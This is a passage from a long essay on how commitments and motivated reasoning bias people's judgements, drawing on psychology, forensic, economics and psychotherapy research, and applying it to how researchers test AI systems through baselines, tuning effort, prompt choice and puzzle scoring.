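Psychologists call this design induced compliance, because the experimenter induces people to act against their own opinion. In later versions, people usually wrote an essay they disagreed with, and the experimenter varied how free they felt to refuse. Having no choice gives people an excuse for what they wrote, just as a $20 payment does, so dissonance theory predicts that people who felt free to refuse would change their minds more.

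Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. At most of the universities, two groups of students wrote arguments for raising their own tuition fees, supposedly for a committee that would decide the matter. The experimenter reminded one group that they could refuse, and simply told the other to start. A third group, also free to refuse, suggested other topics for the committee to look into.

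| Group | How free they felt to refuse (1 to 9) | Average shift in favour of the policy (9-point scale) | How uncomfortable they felt (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for the policy, free to refuse | 6.50 | 1.00 | 2.13 |
| Argued for the policy, told to do it | 4.44 | 0.97 | 2.16 |
| Wrote about other topics, free to refuse | 6.91 | 0.47 | 1.87 |

Writing an essay in favour of the policy raised students' opinion of it by about half a point, and being free to refuse made no difference. Writing it hardly converted anyone, since students who had freely argued for the policy still rated it only 2.6 out of 9 on average.

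Vaidis and colleagues based their design on a 1983 experiment that found a very large effect of choice with ten people per group. Such small groups were common. In *When Replication Fails*, a reply to critics, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) found an average of 17 people per group across 104 earlier essay experiments. They calculate that an 80% chance of detecting an effect of typical size for social psychology requires 86 per group. None of the 104 experiments had groups that large, and none had a plan registered in advance. The many positive results may therefore show only that negative ones went unpublished.

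The most serious objection to the replication is that students in the no-choice group, who were told to write the essay, still felt moderately free, so both groups may have experienced dissonance. Sleegers and colleagues reply that no-choice groups in nine earlier studies reported feeling even freer, and that researchers still interpreted those results as support for the theory. Other critics reanalysed the data and found that essay writers who felt freer had changed their attitudes more. But the students weren't randomly assigned to feel more or less free, and those with strong views on fees may both feel less free and be less likely to change their minds.

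Sleegers and colleagues say they have not disproved dissonance theory, because they tested only one design. They also ask whether anyone would have complained about the length of the essays, or about the pandemic, if the experiment had reproduced the classic effect, which is a fair question for people who have spent careers on the theory. Some of the laboratories in the replication had previously reported that effect, so they had little reason to want the replication to fail.

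### Discomfort, inference or argument

Another American psychologist, Daryl Bem, argued in the 1960s that Festinger's results could be explained without discomfort. In his self-perception theory, people often know their own attitudes only vaguely, and work them out from their behaviour as an outsider would. A student who praises a dull task for $1 concludes that he must have liked it a bit, since hardly anyone would lie for so little. If he is paid $20, he can attribute his praise to the money. Bem described the experiment to people who had not taken part and asked them to guess the students' attitudes. Their guesses followed the same pattern, although they had no dissonance to relieve.

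In the replication, students who argued for the unwelcome policy felt more uncomfortable and conflicted than those who wrote about other topics, which Bem's theory does not predict. But among the students who were free to refuse, the most uncomfortable ended up the least favourable to the policy. If discomfort drives people to change their minds, they might have been expected to shift the most. This result is hard to interpret, because Vaidis and colleagues asked about discomfort only after asking about attitudes, and students who had changed their minds may have felt better by then.

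An older experiment, by Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper in 1974, had seemed to settle the matter in Festinger's favour. They gave people a pill with no active ingredient. Those who believed that the pill would make them tense did not change their attitudes after writing the essay, presumably because they blamed their discomfort on the pill. Like the tranquilliser result that Kunda relied on, this result is hard to explain if discomfort plays no part. The study is one of the small ones, though, with about ten people per group. Some psychologists have since applied Bem's theory to people who state a position slightly more extreme than their own, and Festinger's to people who contradict their own views.

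A third possibility is that the students persuaded themselves. They spent up to five minutes thinking of reasons to raise fees, and some of those reasons may have been good. This explanation requires neither discomfort nor inference from behaviour.

All three explanations could apply to Tomas. He may defend his "never" because giving it up would be uncomfortable, because he infers from his own articles that he is a sceptic, or because he has spent years collecting arguments against language models and remembers them better than the arguments for. If the cause is discomfort, colleagues could help by making it less embarrassing to be wrong, but that would do little if the cause is that he remembers one side's arguments better.

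### Choosing, suffering and spending

A choice can commit a person even without a public statement. In 1956 Jack Brehm asked people to rate household products, let them choose between two they had rated about the same, and then asked them to rate the products again. They rated the chosen product higher and the rejected one lower than before, as if to reassure themselves. Psychologists repeated this "free-choice" experiment for half a century.

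Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, pointed out that the result could appear even if nobody's preferences had changed. Suppose a student rates both language models and robotics 7 out of 10 as research topics. Ratings are rough, and her real liking might be 7.4 for language models and 6.6 for robotics. She is then more likely to choose language models, and if she rates the topics again, she is likely to rate language models higher. Her choice reflected a preference she already had, but averaged over many people, the gap in the second ratings looks like a change of mind.

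Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, show that Chen and Risen's mathematical result is incorrect as stated, although it holds in a narrower form. They also cite experiments in which people chose without seeing the options and still came to prefer what they had picked, even though a blind choice can't reveal an existing preference. But Alós-Ferrer and Granic, in *Does choice change preferences*, used lotteries with real money and found no sign that choosing a lottery made people like it more. Choice may change preferences in some settings, but the older experiments can't show by how much.

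Festinger's followers also thought that people come to value what they have suffered for, an effect called effort justification. In a 1959 experiment by Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills, women applied to join a discussion group about sex. Some first had to read obscene words aloud to a male experimenter, while others took a milder test or none. They then listened to a group discussion that Aronson and Mills had made deliberately boring. The women who had taken the embarrassing test rated it the most interesting. By the same logic, a researcher who has spent years mastering a difficult method may overrate it. But researchers aren't assigned to methods at random, as the women were to tests, and difficult methods also attract people who already thought highly of them.

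Barry Staw's 1976 experiment comes closer to decisions about research funding. Business students played an executive at a company that had two divisions. Some chose which division would get $10 million for research, while others were told that a predecessor had already chosen. All of them then learned how the funded division had done and split another $20 million between the two. Students whose own choice had failed gave that division about $13 million on average, compared with between $8 million and $10 million in the other groups.

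Staw's result, which researchers call escalation of commitment, holds up fairly well against Chen and Risen's kind of objection. If students had favoured their own division only because they always thought it was better, they would have given it just as much after a success, and they didn't. A failing division's possible need for more money doesn't explain the result either, because that need was the same for students who had inherited the failure. Tomas would be escalating if he applied for another five-year grant mainly so that the last one would not have been a waste, and so would Mira if she doubled an agent's budget because she was the one who had approved it.

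### Believing the side one drew

Debating competitions offer a test outside the laboratory, because the organisers assign each speaker a side at random. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments. The debaters learned their topic and side, had 15 minutes to prepare, and answered questions just before they spoke. They could win money for accurate answers.

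For some questions, debaters estimated the probability that a fact helpful to one side was true. In a debate on free movement in the European Union, for example, they estimated the probability that more than 35% of Britons in a survey saw more disadvantages than advantages for their country in Europe's passport-free travel area. Before preparation, the two sides gave the same answers. Afterwards, they differed by about 7 percentage points, each leaning towards the answer that suited its case. Debaters also gave their own side a better chance of winning in the other rooms, by about 6 points. Since these estimates excluded their own debate, they didn't just reflect confidence in their own skill.

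The debaters' views did not clearly converge after an hour of hearing the other side. The gap between the two sides was then about 5 points on facts and 8 on the chance of winning, and neither change was statistically significant. The debaters had been listening, since they could list more arguments for their opponents' side than before. When Schwardmann and colleagues asked about the facts again on the second day, about four-fifths of the remaining gap persisted, although most debaters had argued about other subjects in between.

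The gap in factual beliefs was about 10 points among less experienced debaters and about 4 among more experienced ones, but experience made no difference to the gap in beliefs about the chance of winning. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 had no clear effect on either measure. The competitions' judges, mostly experienced debaters themselves, predicted the size of the bias quite well, so the bias persists even though people in the debating world know about it.

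These effects were modest, averaging about a fifth of the size reported in earlier laboratory studies, and they varied widely between topics. The debaters' side had little influence on how they divided money between charities until after the debate. Even so, the effect on factual beliefs was larger than the effect of the debaters' own politics.

Schwardmann and colleagues trace part of the bias to preparation. Debaters search harder for arguments on their own side, find more of them, and don't correct for the uneven search. A 1995 experiment in their review supports this. Pairs of students negotiated a made-up lawsuit, and their estimates of a fair settlement were about $26,000 closer together when they read the evidence before learning which side they were on. A later replication found an effect about half as large.

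### Arguing about AI in public

Tomas argues that AI is overrated because he believes it, not because he was assigned that side by lot, so the match between his arguments and his beliefs is no sign of bias. The debaters are relevant because arguing that side would probably have moved him somewhat toward believing it even if he had started out neutral.

Some people in the AI debate get their side from someone else. A press officer has to call the new model a breakthrough, a panellist is invited to be the sceptic, and a doctoral student inherits a supervisor's research programme. Expert witnesses hired by one party to a lawsuit are in a similar position. Arguing under instruction can still change a person's own opinion. The students who were told to defend higher fees changed their opinions as much as those who could have refused.

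A 7-point gap between two sides means that each moved by only 3 or 4 points, such as from 50% to about 54%. That is far too little to explain why Mira and Tomas disagree. But the debaters had prepared for 15 minutes and might argue the opposite side in the next round, while a columnist can argue the same side of the AI question for ten years. The effect may build up over that time or level off after the first few articles, and two-day tournaments are too short to show which.

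Bold wording probably makes it worse. The basketball experiments found that people tend to go further when they predict an outcome than when they state its probability. If Tomas privately put the chance of a perfect exam score at 5%, saying "never" committed him to more than he believed. Had he published the 5%, a perfect score would still have counted against him, but he would have had less to explain away. An executive who announces human-level AI "by 2027" while privately putting the chance at a little over 50% has also committed to more than they believe. What forecasters said publicly after their AI predictions failed is better evidence about these reactions than the example of Tomas.

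## Do the commitments of experts change their technical findings?

Debaters win by arguing one side, so perhaps it is unsurprising that they come to believe it a little. But a psychologist who scores an offender's file, or an economist who analyses survey data, is supposed to follow the evidence, and has training and standard methods to help. If that training and those methods protect experts from their own commitments, they might protect Mira and Tomas too. The best evidence comes from courts, clinics and laboratories outside AI, where researchers could sometimes assign experts to a side.

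### Experts who have a side

In American courts, the prosecution and the defence can each hire an expert to judge how dangerous an offender is. Studies of real cases suggest that these experts tend to favour whoever hired them, a pattern known as adversarial allegiance. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* points out that court records can't show why. Lawyers may look for experts who already lean their way, which would be a selection effect.

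In 2013 Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues ruled that out in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* by assigning the experts to sides themselves. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, they recruited 118 experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists by offering a two-day training workshop to anyone who would then do paid consulting. Of these, 108 went on to score the same four real case files on two standard measures of risk, some believing they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

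The prosecution's experts tended to give higher risk scores than the defence's, by as much as 0.85 of a standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap that size means the average prosecution expert gave a higher score than about 80% of the defence's experts.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* reported that the gap was much bigger on the more subjective of the two measures, a psychopathy checklist that asks the expert to judge traits such as lack of remorse. The other measure mostly counts facts, such as the offender's age and earlier convictions. As in Kunda's review, vaguer judgements left more room for bias. Medical Xpress's *Forensic experts may be biased by the side that retains them* (2013) quotes Murrie as saying that the experts' biases "left them less objective than they thought".

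The experiment shows that having a side changed the scores, but it doesn't show that the experts wanted their side to win. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* suggests that they may feel part of a team, or may get tunnel vision and notice mainly the evidence that fits their side's case, which doesn't require wanting that side to win. Spamann (2024) favours an explanation of this second kind for law students, who became biased towards their assigned side within 40 minutes of starting on a case. On this view, people make the evidence fit together into one story, and their side gives them a story to start from.

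Financial incentives don't remove the bias either. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports an experiment in which pairs of business students played the two parties in a $100,000 lawsuit over a road accident. Both read the same 27 pages of evidence and guessed how much a real judge had awarded, with a reward for guessing well. The judge had awarded $30,560. On average, plaintiffs guessed $21,783 more than defendants, and 35% of the pairs failed to settle, although delay cost them both money.

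Other pairs first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. Their guesses differed by only $4,676, and 4% failed to settle. In earlier experiments, telling people about the bias had no effect, because they expected it in their opponent but not in themselves. However, a different simple intervention did not remove the bias among Spamann's law students.

These participants were students, but *Insightful or Wishful* (Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues, 2010) studied practising lawyers. It asked 481 American attorneys how likely they were to reach a minimum goal in a case heading for trial, then compared their answers with the outcomes. The attorneys were overconfident, and those with more years of experience were no better at judging their chances. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) found similar self-serving judgements among Pennsylvania teachers' unions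 and school boards. Neither study assigned people to sides, though, and lawyers partly choose which side to work for.

### Seventy-one teams and one dataset

Most researchers have more freedom than a forensic psychologist following a scoring manual, because they also choose how to analyse their data. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) examined whether political views affect those choices, using an earlier experiment by Breznau and others. In that experiment, 158 researchers in 71 teams received the same data and were asked whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes such as pensions and housing. Before they started, the researchers said whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The teams produced 1,253 estimates in total.

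| Team's view of immigration | Teams | Average estimate (percentage points) | Average score from reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 31 | +1.4 | −0.33 |
| Moderate | 31 | −0.8 | 0.35 |
| Unfavourable | 9 | −1.9 | 0.03 |

Each estimate is the change in support for social programmes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. The two committed groups' estimates differ by 3.3 points before adjustment, and by 8.5 points after Borjas and Breznau adjust for the teams' academic disciplines, skills, experience and size.

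They trace about two-thirds of the adjusted gap to five choices:

- whether to combine questions about different programmes into one measure
- whether to count immigrants already in the country or those arriving each year
- whether to use a multilevel model, which allows for differences between countries and years
- whether to include every country in the survey
- whether to include the survey's 2016 wave

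Each of these choices was defensible either way, and none made much difference on its own, but particular combinations did. Only unfavourable teams used the combinations that gave the most negative results, and only favourable teams used those that gave the most positive ones. Nobody knows whether the teams tried several combinations and kept the one they liked.

According to the original experiment's report, researchers' characteristics did not explain their results. Borjas and Breznau say the report reached that finding because its analysis compared only teams that had made similar modelling choices. If political views affect results through those choices, holding the choices constant hides the effect, just as a study of whether money lengthens life would miss any effect if it held constant everything that money buys.

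Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) reanalysed the data in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding* and concluded that the link is a statistical artefact. The dispute is mostly about the adjustment for discipline, which compares teams only with others of the same disciplinary make-up. This excluded four teams that were alone in their categories, along with 80 estimates that contradicted the hypothesis. With those teams included, the link was no longer statistically significant. *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post about the reanalysis, reports that 81 of the reanalysis's 84 models showed no clear link. The other three were Borjas and Breznau's preferred model and two close variants.

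In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau deny that they made a coding error and see no reason to change their conclusions. They had found a link in 88% of their own 883 models, by a lenient standard of significance. The two pairs of researchers each ran many models on the same data and reached opposite conclusions.

The critics have the better case, because the raw gap is small and the larger one depends on how teams were sorted into disciplines. The direction of the supposed bias isn't obvious either. A reader of the blog post noted that some libertarians favour immigration partly because they hope it will reduce support for welfare. With only nine unfavourable teams, and no experimental assignment of views, the data probably could not have settled the question. The experiment does show that competent researchers can get very different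 answers from identical data, which makes it possible for motives to influence their findings.

The causal evidence is better on how experts judge other people's findings. Borjas and Breznau describe a 1975 experiment in which each psychologist reviewed one of two manuscripts about student activists who had occupied a campus building. The manuscripts differed only in whether they reported that the activists had higher or lower well-being than other students. Left-leaning reviewers rated the manuscript more highly when it reported higher well-being among the activists. In a later experiment, Norwegian researchers rated the same research design more highly when its conclusion suited the liberal left.

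### Testing one's own treatment

Psychotherapy researchers often test treatments that they invented or teach. *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* (Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues, 2015) covers 240 trials from 30 meta-analyses, which pool the results of many trials. Almost 60% of the 240 had an author with an allegiance to the therapy, usually someone who had developed it or had trained or supervised the therapists.

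Trials by a therapy's supporters reported larger benefits than other trials did. The ratio between the two was 1.31, so if other trials found that a therapy doubled the odds of recovery, trials by its supporters would typically find that it multiplied them by about 2.6. The margin of error for this ratio runs from 1.03 to 1.66, and in 12 of the 30 meta-analyses the difference went the other way. For cognitive behavioural therapy, the most heavily tested kind, the ratio was only 1.07, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The ratio was 2.39 when someone had both developed the therapy and trained or supervised the therapists.

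Older estimates of this allegiance effect were far higher. Leichsenring, Abbass and colleagues (2016) cite a 1999 analysis in which researchers' allegiances accounted for 69% of the variation in outcomes. *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research* (Munder, Brütsch and colleagues, 2013) reports an average correlation between allegiance and outcome of 0.26 across 30 meta-analyses, or about 7% of the variation. The size of the correlation also depended on whether the meta-analysts themselves believed that allegiance causes bias.

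None of these correlations shows whether the commitment or the finding came first. A researcher may favour a therapy because earlier trials found that it worked, and later trials may find the same thing because it does work. Munder, Flückiger and colleagues, in *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?*, call this the "true efficacy hypothesis". This objection is reasonable and also applies to AI, since an engineer may have become enthusiastic about language models by watching them succeed.

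One way to test the objection is to compare careful trials with careless ones. If allegiance only reflected which therapy was better, it should predict the results of both equally well. Munder, Gerger and colleagues (2011) found that it predicted results more strongly in trials with weak methods. Dragioti and colleagues found almost no allegiance effect (a ratio of 0.99) where researchers had checked that therapists delivered the treatment properly, compared with a ratio of 1.54 where they hadn't. The first figure comes from only nine comparisons and has a wide margin of error, so checking may not remove the whole effect. Still, the two results suggest that some of the allegiance effect is bias.

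Researchers can produce that bias without altering the data, by comparing the treatment they favour with a weak alternative. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?* found that trials of humanistic therapy, in which the therapist mainly listens and supports, often came from researchers who favoured a rival treatment. Many of these trials also used a version of humanistic therapy that wasn't a genuine treatment. A weak baseline will make a favoured AI system look good in the same way.

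### When a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined what happened after 452 leading life scientists died while still active in research. It compared 3,076 narrow subfields in which they had worked with about 31,000 similar subfields whose leading scientists had not died.

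After a scientist died, the number of papers by their former co-authors fell by about 21% relative to the comparison subfields, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The rise was greatest, at about 38%, for papers that ended up among the most-cited 1% in biomedicine. Most of the extra papers came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before. They drew on newer research and seldom cited the dead scientist.

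In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 leading scientists sat on the panels that award government research grants, and three others edited journals, so few could have used those positions to block ideas they disliked. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were mostly reluctant to challenge such an eminent person. They also found some signs that surviving co-authors kept newcomers out, especially where they held influential positions, although many of these comparisons were not statistically significant.

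The study measured papers and grants, so it can't show what anyone believed. The newcomers generally didn't overturn the subfield's accepted views, and they published no more in total than before, because they had moved from other topics. Most of the effect came from scientists who died relatively young, and it was small for the oldest, which doesn't fit the picture of ageing scientists clinging to old theories. Azoulay and colleagues also note that earlier studies found little evidence that established scientists are slower than novices to accept revolutionary ideas.

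If something similar happens in AI, a famous researcher's commitment could influence a field even if the researcher judged every result fairly. Students and outsiders might avoid a method the researcher had dismissed, and the lack of good results from it would look like evidence that it doesn't work.

### Are skilled reasoners more biased?

Some psychologists have argued that skill makes motivated reasoning worse, because clever people are better at finding excuses. The best-known evidence is an experiment on 1,111 American adults, published in 2017 by the legal scholar Dan Kahan and three colleagues. Some participants saw results from a made-up trial of a skin cream. Among people who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Among those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. Only 75% of users improved, compared with 84% of the others, but the cream can look effective because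 the largest of the four numbers is the count of users who got better.

Other participants saw the same kind of table, but it showed whether crime had risen or fallen in cities that banned carrying concealed handguns. People who were good with numbers did better than others on the skin cream table, but on the handgun table they did better mainly when the right answer suited their politics. The most numerate liberals and conservatives therefore disagreed with each other the most, a result that Kahan called motivated numeracy.

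Later studies have given little support to the idea that more numerate people show more political bias in their reasoning. In 2017 Cristina Ballarini and Steven Sloman found politically biased answers to similar problems, but no extra bias among the most numerate. In 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no link between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large sample chosen to represent Americans.

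Even the original result could reflect confirmation bias rather than motivated reasoning. People who expect a handgun ban to reduce crime may accept a table that seems to support this and check one that seems to contradict it, as they would check any surprising result, and only numerate people can do the check properly.

There is no good reason, then, to think that the most skilled AI researchers are the most biased, or that skill protects them from bias. Experienced debaters were still biased, and experienced attorneys were still overconfident.

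### Does faster feedback protect AI researchers?

AI researchers have one advantage over forensic psychologists, who may never learn whether an offender they called dangerous committed another crime. A researcher who says that a language model can't do a task may see a new model do it within months, and so may everyone who read the claim.

Babcock and colleagues argue that feedback may still not be enough. To learn from losing in court, a litigant would have to recognise that their own judgement was at fault, and it is easier to blame an unfair judge. Tomas and Mira can likewise blame the exam. Political forecasters in Philip Tetlock's studies often made excuses of this kind.

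Feedback also works better for some claims than for others. Scoring an AI system on a fixed exam is like scoring the forensic measure that counts convictions, because two people with opposite hopes should get nearly the same number. Deciding whether the score shows "understanding" or "dependability" is more like scoring the psychopathy checklist, which depends more on judgement, and no later test result will settle the question.

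Many AI developers also test their own systems, like therapists who supervise trials of treatments they invented. The developers decide, for example, how much effort goes into eliciting each system's best performance. But rivals can often rerun an AI test within days, while repeating a psychotherapy trial takes years.

The results on scientists' deaths probably apply least to AI. Azoulay and colleagues doubt that they apply to industrial research, where the market helps decide which approaches survive, or to fields that need very expensive equipment, where insiders are more likely to take over. Much of the leading work in AI is both industrial and expensive.

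Borjas and Breznau warn that AI could also make it much easier to search through possible analyses for one that confirms what a researcher already believes. The teams in the immigration experiment typically submitted about a dozen statistical models each. An AI researcher using software agents could test a system in thousands of ways and see every result before deciding which to publish.

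## How do research commitments get into the testing of AI systems?

Before an AI system gets a score, researchers have to name the ability being tested, pick the tasks, choose a rival for comparison, set up each system, and decide what counts as a correct answer and when to stop. They then decide which results to publish. Most of these decisions have several defensible answers, like the modelling choices in the immigration experiment, so a researcher's hopes can influence them without anyone faking results.

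Suppose Mira and Tomas agree to test whether her language-model agent or the rule-based planner his group built is better at planning delivery routes, and each runs the test separately.

### A program called UNDERSTAND

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976) complained that AI researchers gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND and GOAL, which he called "wishful mnemonics". A researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed what he ought to show, and he may mislead a lot of people, "most prominently himself". McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood something. Ireson-Paine points out in a summary of the paper that McDermott admitted to making the mistakes he ridiculed.

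Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, observed that researchers name a benchmark after the skill they hope it measures, as with the General Language Understanding Evaluation. When a program beats the human score, which usually comes from paid online workers, journalists report that computers are better than people at reading or understanding. Mitchell objected that these tests covered very limited versions of the skills, and that programs could often pass them by exploiting statistical quirks in the questions.

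Language models have improved enormously since 2021, and some of the abilities she described as far off are now ordinary. But the names of the tests are still misleading. A test called "understanding" was poor evidence of understanding when she wrote, and improvements in the models haven't changed that.

Unflattering names cause the same trouble. In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues described language models as "stochastic parrots", and anyone who starts from that label has also assumed what they ought to show. Mira might call her test "real-world planning" while Tomas calls his "constraint satisfaction", and each name makes different tasks seem like the natural choice. McDermott argued from examples and didn't run an experiment, so his argument doesn't establish how much a name changes its author's mind.

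### Faster than what?

Mira takes her tasks from customers' emails, which are full of vague instructions such as "not too early". Tomas uses 400 addresses with strict delivery times. Delivery companies face both kinds of problem, and each researcher has picked the kind that suits the system they favour.

Testing a new method also requires a baseline, the rival method it has to beat. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) examines how researchers chose baselines in one area of physics. Engineers use partial differential equations to describe how air and water flow, and computers solve these equations approximately. Conventional software lets the user trade some accuracy for speed, or the reverse. Many researchers have trained neural networks to produce the solutions faster.

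McGreivy and Hakim set two rules for a fair comparison. Both methods should be equally accurate or take equally long, because a rough answer from a neural network will always look quick next to a very precise answer from conventional software. The conventional method should also be an efficient one for that problem. Of the 76 papers they found that claimed to beat a conventional method, 60 (79%) broke at least one of these rules, and another two probably did.

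McGreivy and Hakim then reran ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the conventional method did better in seven. One neural network that had been reported to be 1,000 times faster was ten times slower, while another with the same reported speedup was still seven times faster. The ten papers weren't a random sample, as they were mostly widely cited work on simpler equations.

Ignorance may be a cause as well as hope. McGreivy and Hakim think that many machine-learning researchers didn't know which conventional methods were best, and that even specialists find this hard to judge. But they also write that careers and well-paid jobs in the field depend on the presumption that machine learning will be useful to science. Ignorance alone should produce some comparisons that are unfair to the neural network. McGreivy and Hakim checked the baselines only in papers that claimed a win,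 so we can't tell whether the four papers that reported a loss had been unfair in this way.

### Twenty tries against one

A researcher can also handicap a rival system by spending less time on it. Suppose Mira's agent and Tomas's planner are equally good at the delivery problems. Across different configurations, each system's scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Mira knows her own agent well, so she tries 20 configurations and keeps the best. She installs Tomas's planner, gets it working and runs it once.

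The highest of 20 draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so Mira should expect a best score of about 73.7% for her agent and a score of 70% for the planner. All 21 scores, 20 for her agent and one for the planner, come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the highest. Her agent therefore wins about 95% of the time, even though every number she reports is true.

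| Configurations tried for the favoured system | Average lead over a rival tried once (standard deviations) | Chance that the favoured system wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 83% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 95% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 99% |

Some of this lead may be real, because one configuration may suit the agent better than the others, but any part that came from luck will disappear when Mira runs the agent again. Suppose half of the variance in scores comes from real differences between configurations and half from luck. Her lead of 3.7 points will then shrink to about 1.9 on average on a fresh set of problems. That smaller lead fairly describes her agent as she has set it up, but it doesn't show that hers is the better system, because Tomas's planner would probably have gained as much from the same tuning.

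Tomas would make the same mistake in reverse if he spent a month on his planner and an afternoon on her agent. This can happen without either of them wanting to cheat, because people know their own system's settings better, enjoy working on it more, and see a disappointing score from it as a fault to fix.

### One prompt and the word "cannot"

Sceptics often want to show that a model lacks an ability, which is harder to do with a few tests than showing that it has one. Suppose that Mira's agent averages 60% across all sensible ways of wording the instructions, with a standard deviation of 8 points, and that she and Tomas agree to count a score of 70% as being able to plan. If Tomas tries one wording, the agent has an 89% chance of scoring below 70%, in which case he reports that it can't plan. If Mira tries 20 wordings, there is also an 89% chance that the agent reaches 70% on at least one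 of them, in which case she reports that it can.

On average, Mira's best score is 15 points higher than Tomas's only score. Mira is wrong if she presents her best score as what customers will get, because they will get something closer to 60%. Tomas makes an error of the same size if he treats one ordinary attempt as the best the agent can do. Supporting the claim that the agent can't do a task takes many attempts, because that claim is about its best possible result. A single good run is also little evidence that the agent is dependable, since dependability is about ordinary results.

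The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf discuss a more general version of Tomas's mistake in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*. They start from psychologists' distinction, used for children and animals, between competence (what someone can do) and performance (what they do on a given test). A child who understands numbers may still fail an arithmetic test because she can't read the questions. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers readily accept such explanations for people but often overlook them for language models, which may fail because the question was oddly posed or because they had too little room to work out the answer.

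They describe a separate bias, in which a researcher dismisses a model's success because the model didn't use a human method. A calculator can add even though it doesn't do it the way a child does.

In 2022, Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at DeepMind, gave an example of an unfair comparison between language models and people. Earlier researchers had found that the models did much worse than people on sentences with several clauses nested inside one another. However, the people had received instructions and practice, but the models had not. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the large models did better than the people had, even on more deeply nested sentences. He also reanalysed the human results and found that people may at first have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences.

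Lampinen's employer, DeepMind, builds language models and so benefits from his conclusion, but anyone with access to a model can rerun the test. I worry more that enthusiasts can use this kind of argument to blame every failure on the prompt. Unless they say which prompt would work and then try it, no result could count against the model.

### Puzzles with no solution

Scoring caused one of the best-known disputes about AI testing, even though it looks like the most mechanical step. In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which used increasingly hard puzzles to test models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The models did well with few discs, but their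 accuracy fell to almost zero by about ten discs.

Critics replied within days. Alex Lawsen wrote the most widely shared reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, and listed the AI model Claude Opus as his co-author. He later explained that he had meant it as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but one of its points was correct and damaging. Another of the Apple puzzles asks the player to ferry pairs of people across a river under certain rules. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, and the Apple team had counted the models as failing those versions.

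The critics also objected to the scoring of the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten discs take 1,023, and the models had to list every move correctly. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would complete seven discs 88% of the time, ten discs 36% of the time and twelve discs less than 2% of the time. Its success rate would fall sharply as discs were added, even though its accuracy on each move stayed the same. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues had made a similar point in 2023 about abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. When they gave credit for partly correct answers, many of these jumps turned into gradual improvement.

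The strongest case for the Apple team rests on other results. The models failed at puzzles whose solutions would easily have fitted within the permitted length. They failed at about the same point even when the researchers gave them the procedure for solving the puzzle, so the problem can't just have been working out the procedure. As the puzzles became too hard for them, the models wrote less reasoning, though they had room for more. One model could make around a hundred correct moves in the disc puzzle but went wrong after about four in a river puzzle that had a solution.

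Later work has supported parts of both cases. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that models could handle river-crossing puzzles with more than a hundred pairs when the puzzles were solvable, but still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight discs. Later in 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues got a small language model to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, making more than a million moves without an error. They gave it the procedure, asked for one move at a time and chose each move by a vote among repeated answers.

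Apple's experiments showed that the models of early 2025 couldn't reliably carry out a long procedure in a single answer. They didn't show that the models' thinking was an illusion, so the title "The Illusion of Thinking" is an unflattering wishful mnemonic. Some commentators pointed out that Apple was behind its competitors in AI and had a reason to belittle their models. But Apple's position isn't evidence of what the researchers wanted, and setting impossible puzzles would have been a mistake whoever did it.

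### When to stop

Suppose again that the agent and the planner are equally good, so that each run of the test is a coin flip between them. Mira plans up to 20 runs but stops as soon as her agent has won more of them than the planner. Her agent will finish ahead about 82% of the time, compared with 50% if she had planned a single run.

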